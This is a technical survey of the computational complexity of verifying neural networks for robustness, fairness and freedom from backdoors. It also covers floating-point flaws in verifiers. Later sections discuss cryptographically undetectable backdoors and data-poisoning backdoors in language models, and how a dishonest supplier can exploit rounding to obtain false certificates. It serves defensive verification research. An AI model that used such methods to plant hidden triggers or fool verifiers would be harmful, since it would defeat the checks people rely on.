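Local robustness, individual fairness and backdoor-freeness all set a requirement for many inputs at once. They differ most clearly in what someone would have to produce to refute each one.

| | Local robustness | Individual fairness | Backdoor-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x₀) | for all x, a, a′: f(x, a) = f(x, a′) | for all triggers τ and target classes t: the success rate of τ for t is below θ |
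| Fixed | the reference input x₀ and the radius ε | the domain and the choice of protected feature | the set of inputs, the trigger's shape and θ |
| Varies | one input near x₀ | the unprotected features and two values of the protected one | the trigger's content and position, the target class and, for each trigger, the input |
| Counterexample | one input | a pair of inputs | a trigger that works on a share of at least θ |
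| A proof covers | the neighbourhood of x₀ | everyone in the domain | every trigger of that shape, on those inputs |

Confirming a counterexample to local robustness takes one run of the network, plus one for x₀ if its class is unknown. Confirming a counterexample to fairness takes two runs. Confirming a backdoor trigger takes at least one run for every image in the test set, because a patch that turns a single 3 into a 7 may be just an ordinary adversarial example.

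### An early common language

Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, tried to state many properties in one language. At the time, each verifier had its own input format and usually handled only one or two kinds of property. In SOCRATES, every property has the form

for all x₁, …, xₖ: precondition implies postcondition.

The variables are inputs to the network, and the precondition and postcondition combine equations and inequalities with "and" and "or". For local robustness, the precondition is that x lies within ε of a constant x₀, and the postcondition is that the network gives x and x₀ the same label. Global robustness replaces the constant with a second variable y. For fairness, the precondition is that x and y differ in the sensitive feature and agree in all the others.

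Because these properties all have the same form, one algorithm can look for violations of any of them. Pham and colleagues turn the precondition and the negated postcondition into a number that is zero exactly when the inputs violate the property. They add the numbers for conditions joined by "and", multiply those for conditions joined by "or", and minimise the result.

They also collected 12,347 tasks from published work and their own networks, and had not met one that the format could not express. None of the tasks concerned backdoors, however. The absence of a trigger that works on every input in a region A has the form

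for all τ there is an x in A: f(x with τ written over it) ≠ t,

and the language has no "there is".

Newer languages have a similar gap. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that accepts both "for all" and "there is", but not one nested inside the other. The paper attributes this restriction to the solvers, which can only determine whether some choice of inputs satisfies a list of constraints. Complexity theory suggests that nesting also makes the problem inherently harder.

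### NP, co-NP and the level above

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, for example in n² or n³ steps for a problem of size n. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but the question was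 still open in December 2026.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. "Is this network robust at x₀?" is in co-NP because a counterexample proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every "yes" answer, and a proof of robustness may have to go through exponentially many combinations of ReLU states.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in the class quickly.

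The next level up, Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there a y such that, for all z, some easily checked condition holds?" In a board game, for example, one might ask whether White has a first move that is good against every reply. Checking a suggested move still requires considering every reply, which is a co-NP question. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes Σ₂ᵖ as NP with access to an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any co-NP question in a single step. Questions that begin with "for all" and continue with "is there" form the class Π₂ᵖ.

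Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" adds a level, and together the levels make up the polynomial hierarchy. Researchers believe that every level contains problems the levels below do not, but nobody has proved it. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the higher ones would be equal to them too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy.

The complexity also rises from co-NP to Σ₂ᵖ for questions about explanations. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), it is co-NP-complete to check whether given features of an input fix a network's answer, whatever the other features are. Deciding whether some small set of features does so is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A trigger that works on every input also fixes the answer through a few features, but the attacker chooses the values of those features, whereas in an explanation they come from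 the input.

### How the quantifiers set the level

Wurm derives the level of a property from its quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there is". The starting point is that a ReLU network can be written as a formula. The relation y = ReLU(z) means the same as

(y = z and z ≥ 0) or (y = 0 and z ≤ 0),

and z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Joining these conditions for all neurons gives a formula whose length is proportional to the size of the network. It contains no quantifiers and never multiplies two unknowns, because the weights are fixed numbers. Any quantifiers must therefore come from the property.

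In 1985 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved that, for statements in this kind of arithmetic, the number of switches between "for all" and "there is" determines the level of the hierarchy. The values of the neurons are extra variables, but they don't add a switch, because the inputs determine them. Sontag's result therefore places the following questions about ReLU networks in the hierarchy.

| Question | Quantifiers | Class |
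|---|---|---|
| Can some input in a region produce an output in a given range? | there is x | NP-complete |
| Does every input in a region produce an output in a given range? (interval verification) | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Does switching the protected feature always leave the class unchanged? | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Are the outputs independent of certain secret inputs? (non-interference) | for all x, x′ | co-NP-complete |
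| Does one trigger with quantised values work on every input in a region? | there is τ, for all x | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The same with continuous values | there is τ, for all x | in Σ₂ᵖ, hardness open |
| Does every input in a region have a small change that alters its class? | for all x, there is δ | in Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |

"Quantised" means that each value comes from a finite list, such as the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. The property in the third row is individual fairness for a protected feature with two values. Wurm calls it counterfactual fairness, although it involves no causal model.

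*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes the problem in the second row as the one that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN solve. It finds that this problem is co-NP-complete even for networks four neurons wide.

A direct argument also shows membership in co-NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) certifies a violation by the state of every ReLU and the condition that fails, because writing down the offending input might take too many digits. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether some input produces those states and fails that condition. For fairness, the certificate contains the ReLU states of both copies of the network.

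Fairness is on the same level as local robustness, since the second copy of the network adds variables but no new kind of quantifier. Including tolerances in the definition doesn't change the level, and neither does the confidence condition that Athavale and colleagues add, at least once they have replaced the softmax with straight segments. In practice, fairness over a whole domain is much harder to prove than robustness around one input. The complexity class doesn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't distinguish 2⁵⁰ cases from 2¹⁰⁰ if both numbers grow exponentially with the network.

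Wurm's argument works only if the weights are constants. If they can vary, for instance because of memory faults, the formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values. Wurm proves that it is then ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some permitted combination of weights and inputs leads to a given output. The class ∃ℝ covers questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger. The result holds however small the permitted deviations are, and even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

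Repairing a network also involves unknown weights, since the question is whether there are weights that work for all inputs. Ma and colleagues' fairness repair avoids this difficulty by changing only the last layer to make the network provably fair. Duality also removes the switch between quantifiers by replacing "for all hidden values" with "there is a dual solution".

### One logic puzzle, three hardness proofs

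To prove that a problem is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into it. Wurm starts from logical formulas made of clauses, such as

(u or v) and (u or not v).

The standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. In this example, u = true satisfies them all, whatever v is.

Wurm builds a ReLU network that counts satisfied clauses. It has one input z for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

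1. For each variable, the network computes a truth value, 2(z − ½), and a truth value for its negation, 2(½ − z). It clips both to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs each.
2. For each clause, it adds up the truth values of the parts and clips the sum at 1.
3. It adds up the results for all clauses. Call this sum M.

If every input is 0 or 1, M is exactly the number of satisfied clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher maximum, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 (with ½ going to 0) gives an assignment that satisfies at least M clauses. So for a formula with m clauses, the maximum of M is m if the formula has a solution and at most m − 1 if it has none.

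This network is enough to show that local robustness is hard. Class A gets the constant score m − ½, and class B gets the score M. If every input is ½, all truth values are 0, so M is 0 and the class is A. The region within ε = ½ of this point contains every combination of zeros and ones. The classifier is robust in this region exactly when the formula has no solution.

Fairness needs only one more input, the protected feature a. (This version is slightly simpler than Wurm's.) Class A gets the constant score m + ½, and class B gets the score M + a. For a = 0, B never wins, because M is at most m. For a = 1, B wins if M exceeds m − ½, which is possible only if the formula has a solution. The network is therefore unfair exactly when the formula has a solution, and rounding the unprotected features of anyone it treats unfairly gives a solution. In the example, with u = 1 and v = 0, class B scores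 2 for a = 0 and 3 for a = 1, while class A always scores 2.5. A fast and complete fairness verifier could thus solve every problem in NP.

For non-interference, Wurm uses a single output that is zero unless M exceeds m − 1. If all inputs are secret, the output is independent of them only if it is constant, which again means the formula has no solution.

The proof for triggers reuses the network with the scores m − ½ and M, but divides the variables into two groups. The attacker's patch covers the first group and may contain only zeros and ones. The target class is A. A trigger then works on every input exactly when it gives the first group values for which no values of the second group satisfy the formula. Deciding whether such values exist for the first group is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

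Suppose the patch in the example covers u. Setting u = 0 leaves the clauses "v" and "not v", which cannot both hold, so M is at most 1. This is below class A's score of 1.5, so the trigger forces class A on every input. Setting u = 1 satisfies both clauses and forces class B on every input.

Nobody would train such networks, and these results all concern the worst case. Local robustness is co-NP-complete too, yet the best tools solve most of the problems in the annual competition. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can also have many easy cases.

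### Why repeated robustness queries cannot be enough

An auditor might try to rule out triggers by querying a robustness verifier repeatedly, choosing each query based on the earlier results. Even if each query took no time, the verifier would only be an oracle for co-NP. The problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with such an oracle form the class Δ₂ᵖ, which lies inside Σ₂ᵖ.

Trigger detection is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If a method based on a limited number of robustness queries always gave the right answer, Σ₂ᵖ would be contained in Δ₂ᵖ and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Wurm concludes that backdoor detection is harder than robustness certification and that no such method can be complete. This conclusion relies on the belief that the hierarchy does not collapse.

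The result does not rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to reach an answer. One such method is to prove that enough individual images resist every patch. It is sound and takes few queries. The result also allows methods that make exponentially many queries, such as using the verifier to check, for each possible trigger, whether it works on every input in the region.

For patches of a fixed size, the number of possible contents is a constant, however large the image and the network are. The problem is then in co-NP, and Wurm's hardness proof does not apply because it requires patches that grow with the formula. Fixing the size does not help in practice because the constant is so large, but it means the theorem cannot explain why small patches are hard to rule out.

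The cryptographic proof that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor is a different kind of result, because it concerns one method of planting it. Wurm notes that neither result implies the other.

### Why a listed test set is easier

Wurm's trigger has to work on every input in a region, and a few inequalities can describe a region with infinitely many inputs. If the inputs are instead a list of N images, the second quantifier, "for all x", can be replaced with N separate conditions.

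One can check a proposed trigger with quantised values by stamping it on every image in the list, running the network and counting the images classified as the target class. This takes polynomial time for any threshold θ, so the trigger is a short certificate. Deciding whether a successful trigger exists is therefore in NP, and deciding whether none exists is in co-NP, as are local robustness and fairness.

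Proving the absence of a trigger is co-NP-complete even for a list of one image. For the clause-counting network, if every input of that image is ½ and the patch covers the whole image, finding a trigger for class B is the same as solving the formula. If the patch must be smaller than the image, the same argument works after adding pixels that the network ignores.

Existing tools address this easier version. Pham and Sun define the success rate over a chosen test set. VPN, search tools such as DeBackdoor, and the verifiers for universal perturbations also work with finite sets of images.

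Contrary to Wurm's claims, when the test set is finite, the Σ₂ᵖ result does not set a lower bound on the difficulty of Pham and Sun's problem, and it does not rule out replacing their search for a trigger with a limited number of verification calls. Pham and Sun also leave the patch pixels as unknowns for a solver, rather than going through candidate triggers one by one as Wurm's account suggests.

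A single query can check whether one trigger at a given position works on all K images in a list. In the query language of Roy and colleagues, one would declare K copies of the network, one per image, fix the pixels outside the patch to those of the image, and require the pixels under the patch to be the same in every copy. Even the language of SOCRATES can express the absence of such a trigger, as a "for all" statement over K inputs whose postcondition is that at least one of them is not assigned to the target class.

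A success rate below 100% is harder to encode. For a trigger that must work on at least 13 of 16 images, a query built only from "and" and "or" can list the 560 possible sets of 13 images. For 9,000 of 10,000 images, such a list would be far too long. A mixed-integer program can count the successes with one extra binary variable per image, but it still needs 10,000 copies of the network. Because such a query is so large, Pham and Sun draw only five or ten images at a time and use statistics for the rest.

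The proof in the easier version covers only the listed images. An auditor might want to cover every image that a generator network can produce, which would be closer to "all realistic images". That set is again a region, so the question returns to the second level.

Using a probability distribution instead of a list creates a counting problem, because one must then determine how many inputs a trigger works on. Wurm points out that demographic parity also involves a proportion instead of a yes-or-no answer, and that none of the problems in the paper has been classified in its counting form. Wurm expects the counting versions of the co-NP problems to be complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions.

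### Continuous triggers solve a different problem

Many search methods treat the pixels of a trigger as continuous, so that they can improve them step by step with gradients. This can change the answer. Consider the formula with the single clause

(u or not u),

which is true for either value of u. In Wurm's network, class A has the score ½ and M is 1 for both u = 0 and u = 1, so no trigger made of zeros and ones can force class A. But u = ½ makes both truth values zero. M falls to 0 and class A wins. The attacker has in effect declined to choose between true and false, which is impossible in the logic puzzle.

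Using ½ never leaves an attacker worse off, because lower truth values can only reduce M. The hardness proof therefore fails for continuous triggers. Continuous trigger detection is in Σ₂ᵖ, and it is at least as hard as interval verification, since the patch may cover only pixels that the network ignores. It is not known whether the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Wurm thinks a proof that it is easier would be more interesting, because continuous search would then be solving a simpler substitute for the real problem.

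Wurm uses this difference to explain reported triggers that nobody planted, but the example supports that explanation less well for real images than for black and white pixels. With 256 brightness levels, an attacker can set u to 127/255, just below ½. M is then only 1/255, so this trigger works too. Excluding it would require truth values that rise from 0 to 1 within half a brightness level, with a slope of 510 instead of 2. A trained network could contain such a steep step, but this is probably not a common cause of false triggers.

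The mismatch between continuous and quantised pixel values affects searches more than proofs. Every quantised trigger is also a continuous one, so a proof that no continuous trigger works also rules out all quantised triggers. Pham and Sun let each patch pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so their "safe" results for sets of images also hold for quantised pixels. A trigger found by a search should be rounded to real pixel values and tested again, because rounding may stop it from working.

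Fairness checks can go wrong in the same way. Pham and colleagues took a person with age code 4 from an income dataset and looked for a different age, race or sex that would change the network's prediction. In less than a second, their tool found a counterexample with age code 2.8769. If the codes stand for age bands, as they appear to, no such person exists, and the check would have to test codes 2 and 3 separately.

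### Exact independence and its approximate versions

Non-interference requires every output score to stay exactly the same when the secret inputs change. Wurm considers this the wrong specification for a trained network. If the secret feature correlates with anything in the training data, the network will almost certainly learn some dependence on it, often far too small to matter.

Individual fairness is less strict than non-interference because it compares only the predicted classes. In the credit network from the earlier sections, the protected feature shifts everyone's score by 0.2, so non-interference fails for every applicant, but individual fairness fails only for those near the decision boundary. Almost every trained network in the fairness experiments violated even this weaker requirement.

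As a more useful alternative, Wurm proposes comparing the outputs of two populations, A₁ and A₂:

for all x in A₁ there is an x′ in A₂: d(N(x), N(x′)) ≤ δ,

and the same with the populations exchanged. Here N(x) is the list of output scores and d is a distance. In words, any scores that a member of one group can get, some member of the other group can get too, up to a difference of δ. The switch from "for all" to "there is" puts the property in Π₂ᵖ. Wurm conjectures that it is complete for that class, and describes the gap between the property that is easy to check and the one people want as exactly one such switch.

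But tolerating small differences does not by itself require a second quantifier. One can keep the original pairs and limit how much their scores differ:

for all x, x′ with the same public inputs: d(N(x), N(x′)) ≤ δ.

This specification uses only "for all" quantifiers, so it stays in co-NP. It has nearly the same form as the global robustness property that SABRE verifies, and the credit network satisfies it for δ = 0.2. Wurm lists as an open problem whether any specification between the exact property and the comparison of populations is both meaningful and on the first level. This one seems to qualify, provided that someone can say how large a difference in scores matters.

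For fairness, comparing populations also gives a weaker guarantee than comparing individuals. Suppose a network gives an applicant with credit record x, between 0 and 1, the score |x − a|, where a is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The first group gets the score x and the second gets 1 − x. Both groups can receive every score from 0 to 1, so the populations match even for δ = 0. Yet an applicant with a record of 0.9 scores 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

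Wurm describes the guarantee mainly as protection against someone inferring group membership from the output, but it can fail to prevent that too. If nearly all applicants have records around 0.9, a score of 0.1 almost certainly belongs to someone with a = 1. This can happen because the property depends only on which scores are possible in each group, not on how often they occur.

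## What a proof says about the network that is deployed

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers and assume every sum and product is exact, but the software that runs the network rounds almost every result. Manino and colleagues note that PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine learning libraries, use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, which keep about seven significant decimal digits. A proof that is correct for the exact function can therefore be wrong for the program people use.

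### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a much cruder machine rounds every result to three significant digits. Class A's score is the sum of a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = −99.9, and class B always scores 0.3.

- **(a + b) + c:** 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which the machine rounds to 100. Then 100 − 99.9 = 0.1, so class B wins.
- **a + (b + c):** 0.4 − 99.9 = −99.5, which needs no rounding. Then 100 − 99.5 = 0.5, so class A wins.

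The exact sum is 0.5. Both cases use the same input and weights and differ only in the order of addition. With 32-bit numbers the errors are usually far smaller, so they can reverse a comparison only when the two values are much closer. But one neuron may add up thousands of terms, and the order depends on the processor, the library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

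In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used floating-point error to find counterexamples to the robustness proofs of two verifiers. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examined how much the problem matters in practice, using a robustness certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has been formally proved correct. A search found false certificates for each of three image classifiers, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, 0.141 to 0.3, a search through ordinary images found none.

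Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors much larger while leaving the exact function almost unchanged. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. Rounding is a minor concern for a network trained in good faith, but a dishonest supplier can use it to get false certificates.

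### What rounding does to each property

Suppose rounding can shift the difference between two scores by at most E. A proof of local robustness usually gives a lower bound on the margin over the whole neighbourhood. If that bound is greater than E, the predicted class stays the same in floating point too.

Fairness over a whole domain has no such safety margin, because the domain normally includes inputs arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. Whether the proof still holds for the deployed network depends on why two runs that differ only in the protected feature agree. If the network gives that feature a weight of zero and the order of addition is fixed, both runs make the same rounding errors and the network stays fair. In another network, the protected feature might raise the score along one path and lower it by the same amount along another. The two effects cancel in exact arithmetic,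 so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can prove this network fair too. But rounding in the deployed network may leave a small remainder, which can change the answer for an applicant near the boundary.

The confidence condition of Athavale and colleagues solves only part of this problem, because it requires high confidence in only one of the two runs. In the other run, the top two classes may still have almost equal scores.

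Manino and colleagues show that monotonicity, a two-run property, can fail even for a single activation function. Mathematically, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, so the program is not monotonic.

If the order of addition can vary between runs, even two identical applications may get different answers. Fairness would then have to mean that every answer a man might get matches every answer an otherwise identical woman might get, so all of the man's possible answers must also match each other. A single near-tie whose result can differ between runs violates this requirement, even if the network ignores sex.

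A proof of backdoor-freeness can tolerate more small margins because it only has to cover a share of the images. In the earlier example, 901 of 9,000 images had to resist every patch to rule out a 90% success rate. If a verifier proves 2,000 images resistant and 100 of them have margins below E, the remaining 1,900 are still enough.

Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, since one can run them on the deployed software. Manino and colleagues did this for 208 properties from the annual verification competition that tools had refuted. For two of the properties, none of the reported counterexamples violated the property in the translated C program.

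### Verifiers that allow only for their own rounding

Many verifiers allow for rounding, but only in their own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network might produce.

To be safe, interval arithmetic on the three-digit machine rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. For a + (b + c) nothing needs rounding, so the result is the single value 0.5. That is the exact sum, but it misses the 0.1 that the other order produces. For (a + b) + c, the first sum becomes [100, 101] and the final result is [0.1, 1.1], which contains both values. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the fixed order that the deployed network uses. They also prove that if the network may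 use any order, an interval calculation can miss a possible result for some inputs.

One study tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify (the mixed-integer tool of Tjeng and colleagues), MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN ran in three configurations, so there were ten verifier setups in total. The test networks were versions of a digit classifier altered to behave differently depending on the computing environment. A practically sound verifier should not have certified any of the 100 test images.

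| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that certified no image |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy case | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

Every verifier failed at least two of the four tests. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the harder case, a result Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. In the hardest case, the altered behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments they tried. The verifiers' failure there is a gap in the guarantee, but it caused no wrong answers in these runs.

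No property that quantifies only over inputs can express this kind of dependence. "For all x in D, f(x) lies in S" can be true of the exact function while the deployed program violates it. The specification has to include the environment:

for all x in D and every output z that the environment can produce for x: z lies in S.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They think such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the environment, preferably a fixed order of addition with known precision and rounding rules. They suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest sum is NP-hard.

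### Proofs that include the rounding

Murray's method avoids searching for the worst order by using a bound on rounding error that holds for all of them. It starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the exact margin can change as the input changes. The ordinary check requires the margin at x to exceed Lε. Murray's check is

m(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m(x) is the margin that the floating-point network produces at x. E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network. The argument has to pass from floating point to exact arithmetic at x and back again at the other input. If the margin is 0.5, Lε is 0.3 and each error is at most 0.05, then 0.1 is left and the proof succeeds. A fairness proof based on margins would likewise need an error bound for each of its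 two runs.

For most networks, the share of test images with a certificate falls only slightly; on MNIST it falls from 95.74% to 95.50%. It falls most on CIFAR-10, from 46.12% to 18.90%. Comparing each run with a 64-bit run of the same network allows tighter error bounds, which raise the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. The method certifies nothing at 16 bits. It also certifies none of the images whose certificates Murray had refuted, including those for the altered networks.

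The guarantee applies to only one number format and assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately according to the usual standard. Specialised chips that merge several operations may not do so. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is written in ordinary Python and has no such proof.

Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and apply general software verifiers, which model each rounding step. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small programs with expected answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight verifiers with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest.

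CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 without an error. PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. The average success rate was 42% for single layers but only 3% for the reinforcement-learning networks, whose layers have 64 to 256 neurons. Progress has not been steady. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs with ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114 with none. None of the benchmark's nine categories concerns fairness or backdoors.

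### Finite precision and worst-case difficulty

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that rounding usually does not make verification harder in principle, despite the poor results of software verifiers. Searching for a counterexample is NP-complete in exact arithmetic and remains NP-complete for a network whose weights are already in a finite format.

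Membership in NP is even simpler to prove than with exact arithmetic. An input in a finite format has a limited number of digits, so it is itself a short certificate, and running the network checks it. For fairness, the certificate is a pair of inputs. If the order of addition can vary, the certificate can also include the order.

The problem can become harder when the number format is part of the question. If the weights are given exactly and the format has a million bits, specifying the format's size takes only the seven digits of "1,000,000", but writing down a single input may take a million. If the specification consists of linear inequalities, a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does, and the problem stays NP-complete. With bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits, every counterexample may be long, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for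 fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent width. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including the whole polynomial hierarchy. Alsmann and colleagues leave the exact class open for general floating-point numbers.

An earlier proof of PSPACE-hardness seemed to show that quantisation itself made verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues trace the increase in difficulty to the richer specification language instead, and conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible. Their conclusion concerns how difficulty grows in the worst case, and does not explain how to close the present gap between software verifiers and tools that assume exact arithmetic.

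### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Even if a proof includes every rounding step, the network may contain a hidden backdoor that the proof does not cover. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions such as the hardness of certain lattice problems, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. This is possible in any classifier if the tester can only query it, and in some simple kinds of network even if the tester sees all the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that in a certain class of deep networks, versions with and without a backdoor can be so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart.

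Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a significant obstacle to certifying robustness, because a network in which every input has an adversarial example can look just like a robust one. A sound verifier would still not certify the non-robust network.

1. The verifier never certifies the tampered network as robust, since the certificate would be false.
2. If it regularly certified honest networks, its answers would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two.
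3. No such test exists, so the verifier must almost always fail on the honest networks too.

The theorem therefore limits how often an efficient verifier can succeed on such networks, but any proofs the verifier finds are still valid. It also follows that if an efficient verifier regularly succeeds on honest networks from some training method, nobody can undetectably give networks trained by that method a backdoor that violates the proved property.

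The same holds for triggers. A proof that no 3 by 3 patch reaches a 90% success rate on a test set covers every such patch, however well somebody has hidden it, because the verifier bounds the network's output for all possible pixel values rather than detecting traces of tampering. But the proof covers only the stated class of changes. A proof about fixed patches does not exclude the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which alters each input differently.

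The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues instead lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this class contain such pairs too, but under cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. An exhaustive search could find a pair, but it would not show whether the trainer knew about it. Because the trainer's advantage is secret knowledge, no property of the network's behaviour can capture it.

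Attackers who can only poison the training data are more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for activating the backdoor enters training only through the labels. If training can teach the network this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

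Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule, though, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which someone auditing an unfamiliar network usually lacks. It also does not apply to a supplier who controls the whole training process and can choose the random numbers or edit the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss some defences that do not require detecting the backdoor. A client could demand a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm, provided the supplier did not choose the random numbers. This works if the client only needs computing power, but is much harder if the supplier also contributes expertise. Further training by the client may not help, since some of the backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows how large the attacker's changes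 can be, but the noise needed may make the network useless.

Failure to prove a network safe is not evidence of a backdoor. The bounds may be too loose, the verifier may run out of time, or the allowance for rounding may use up the margin. For Murray's unaltered CIFAR-10 network, the exact-arithmetic check certified 46.1% of the test images, and attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust, which left 20.5% undecided. Where a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient verifier returns "unknown" almost equally often for the honest and the tampered network, so that answer cannot count against the supplier.
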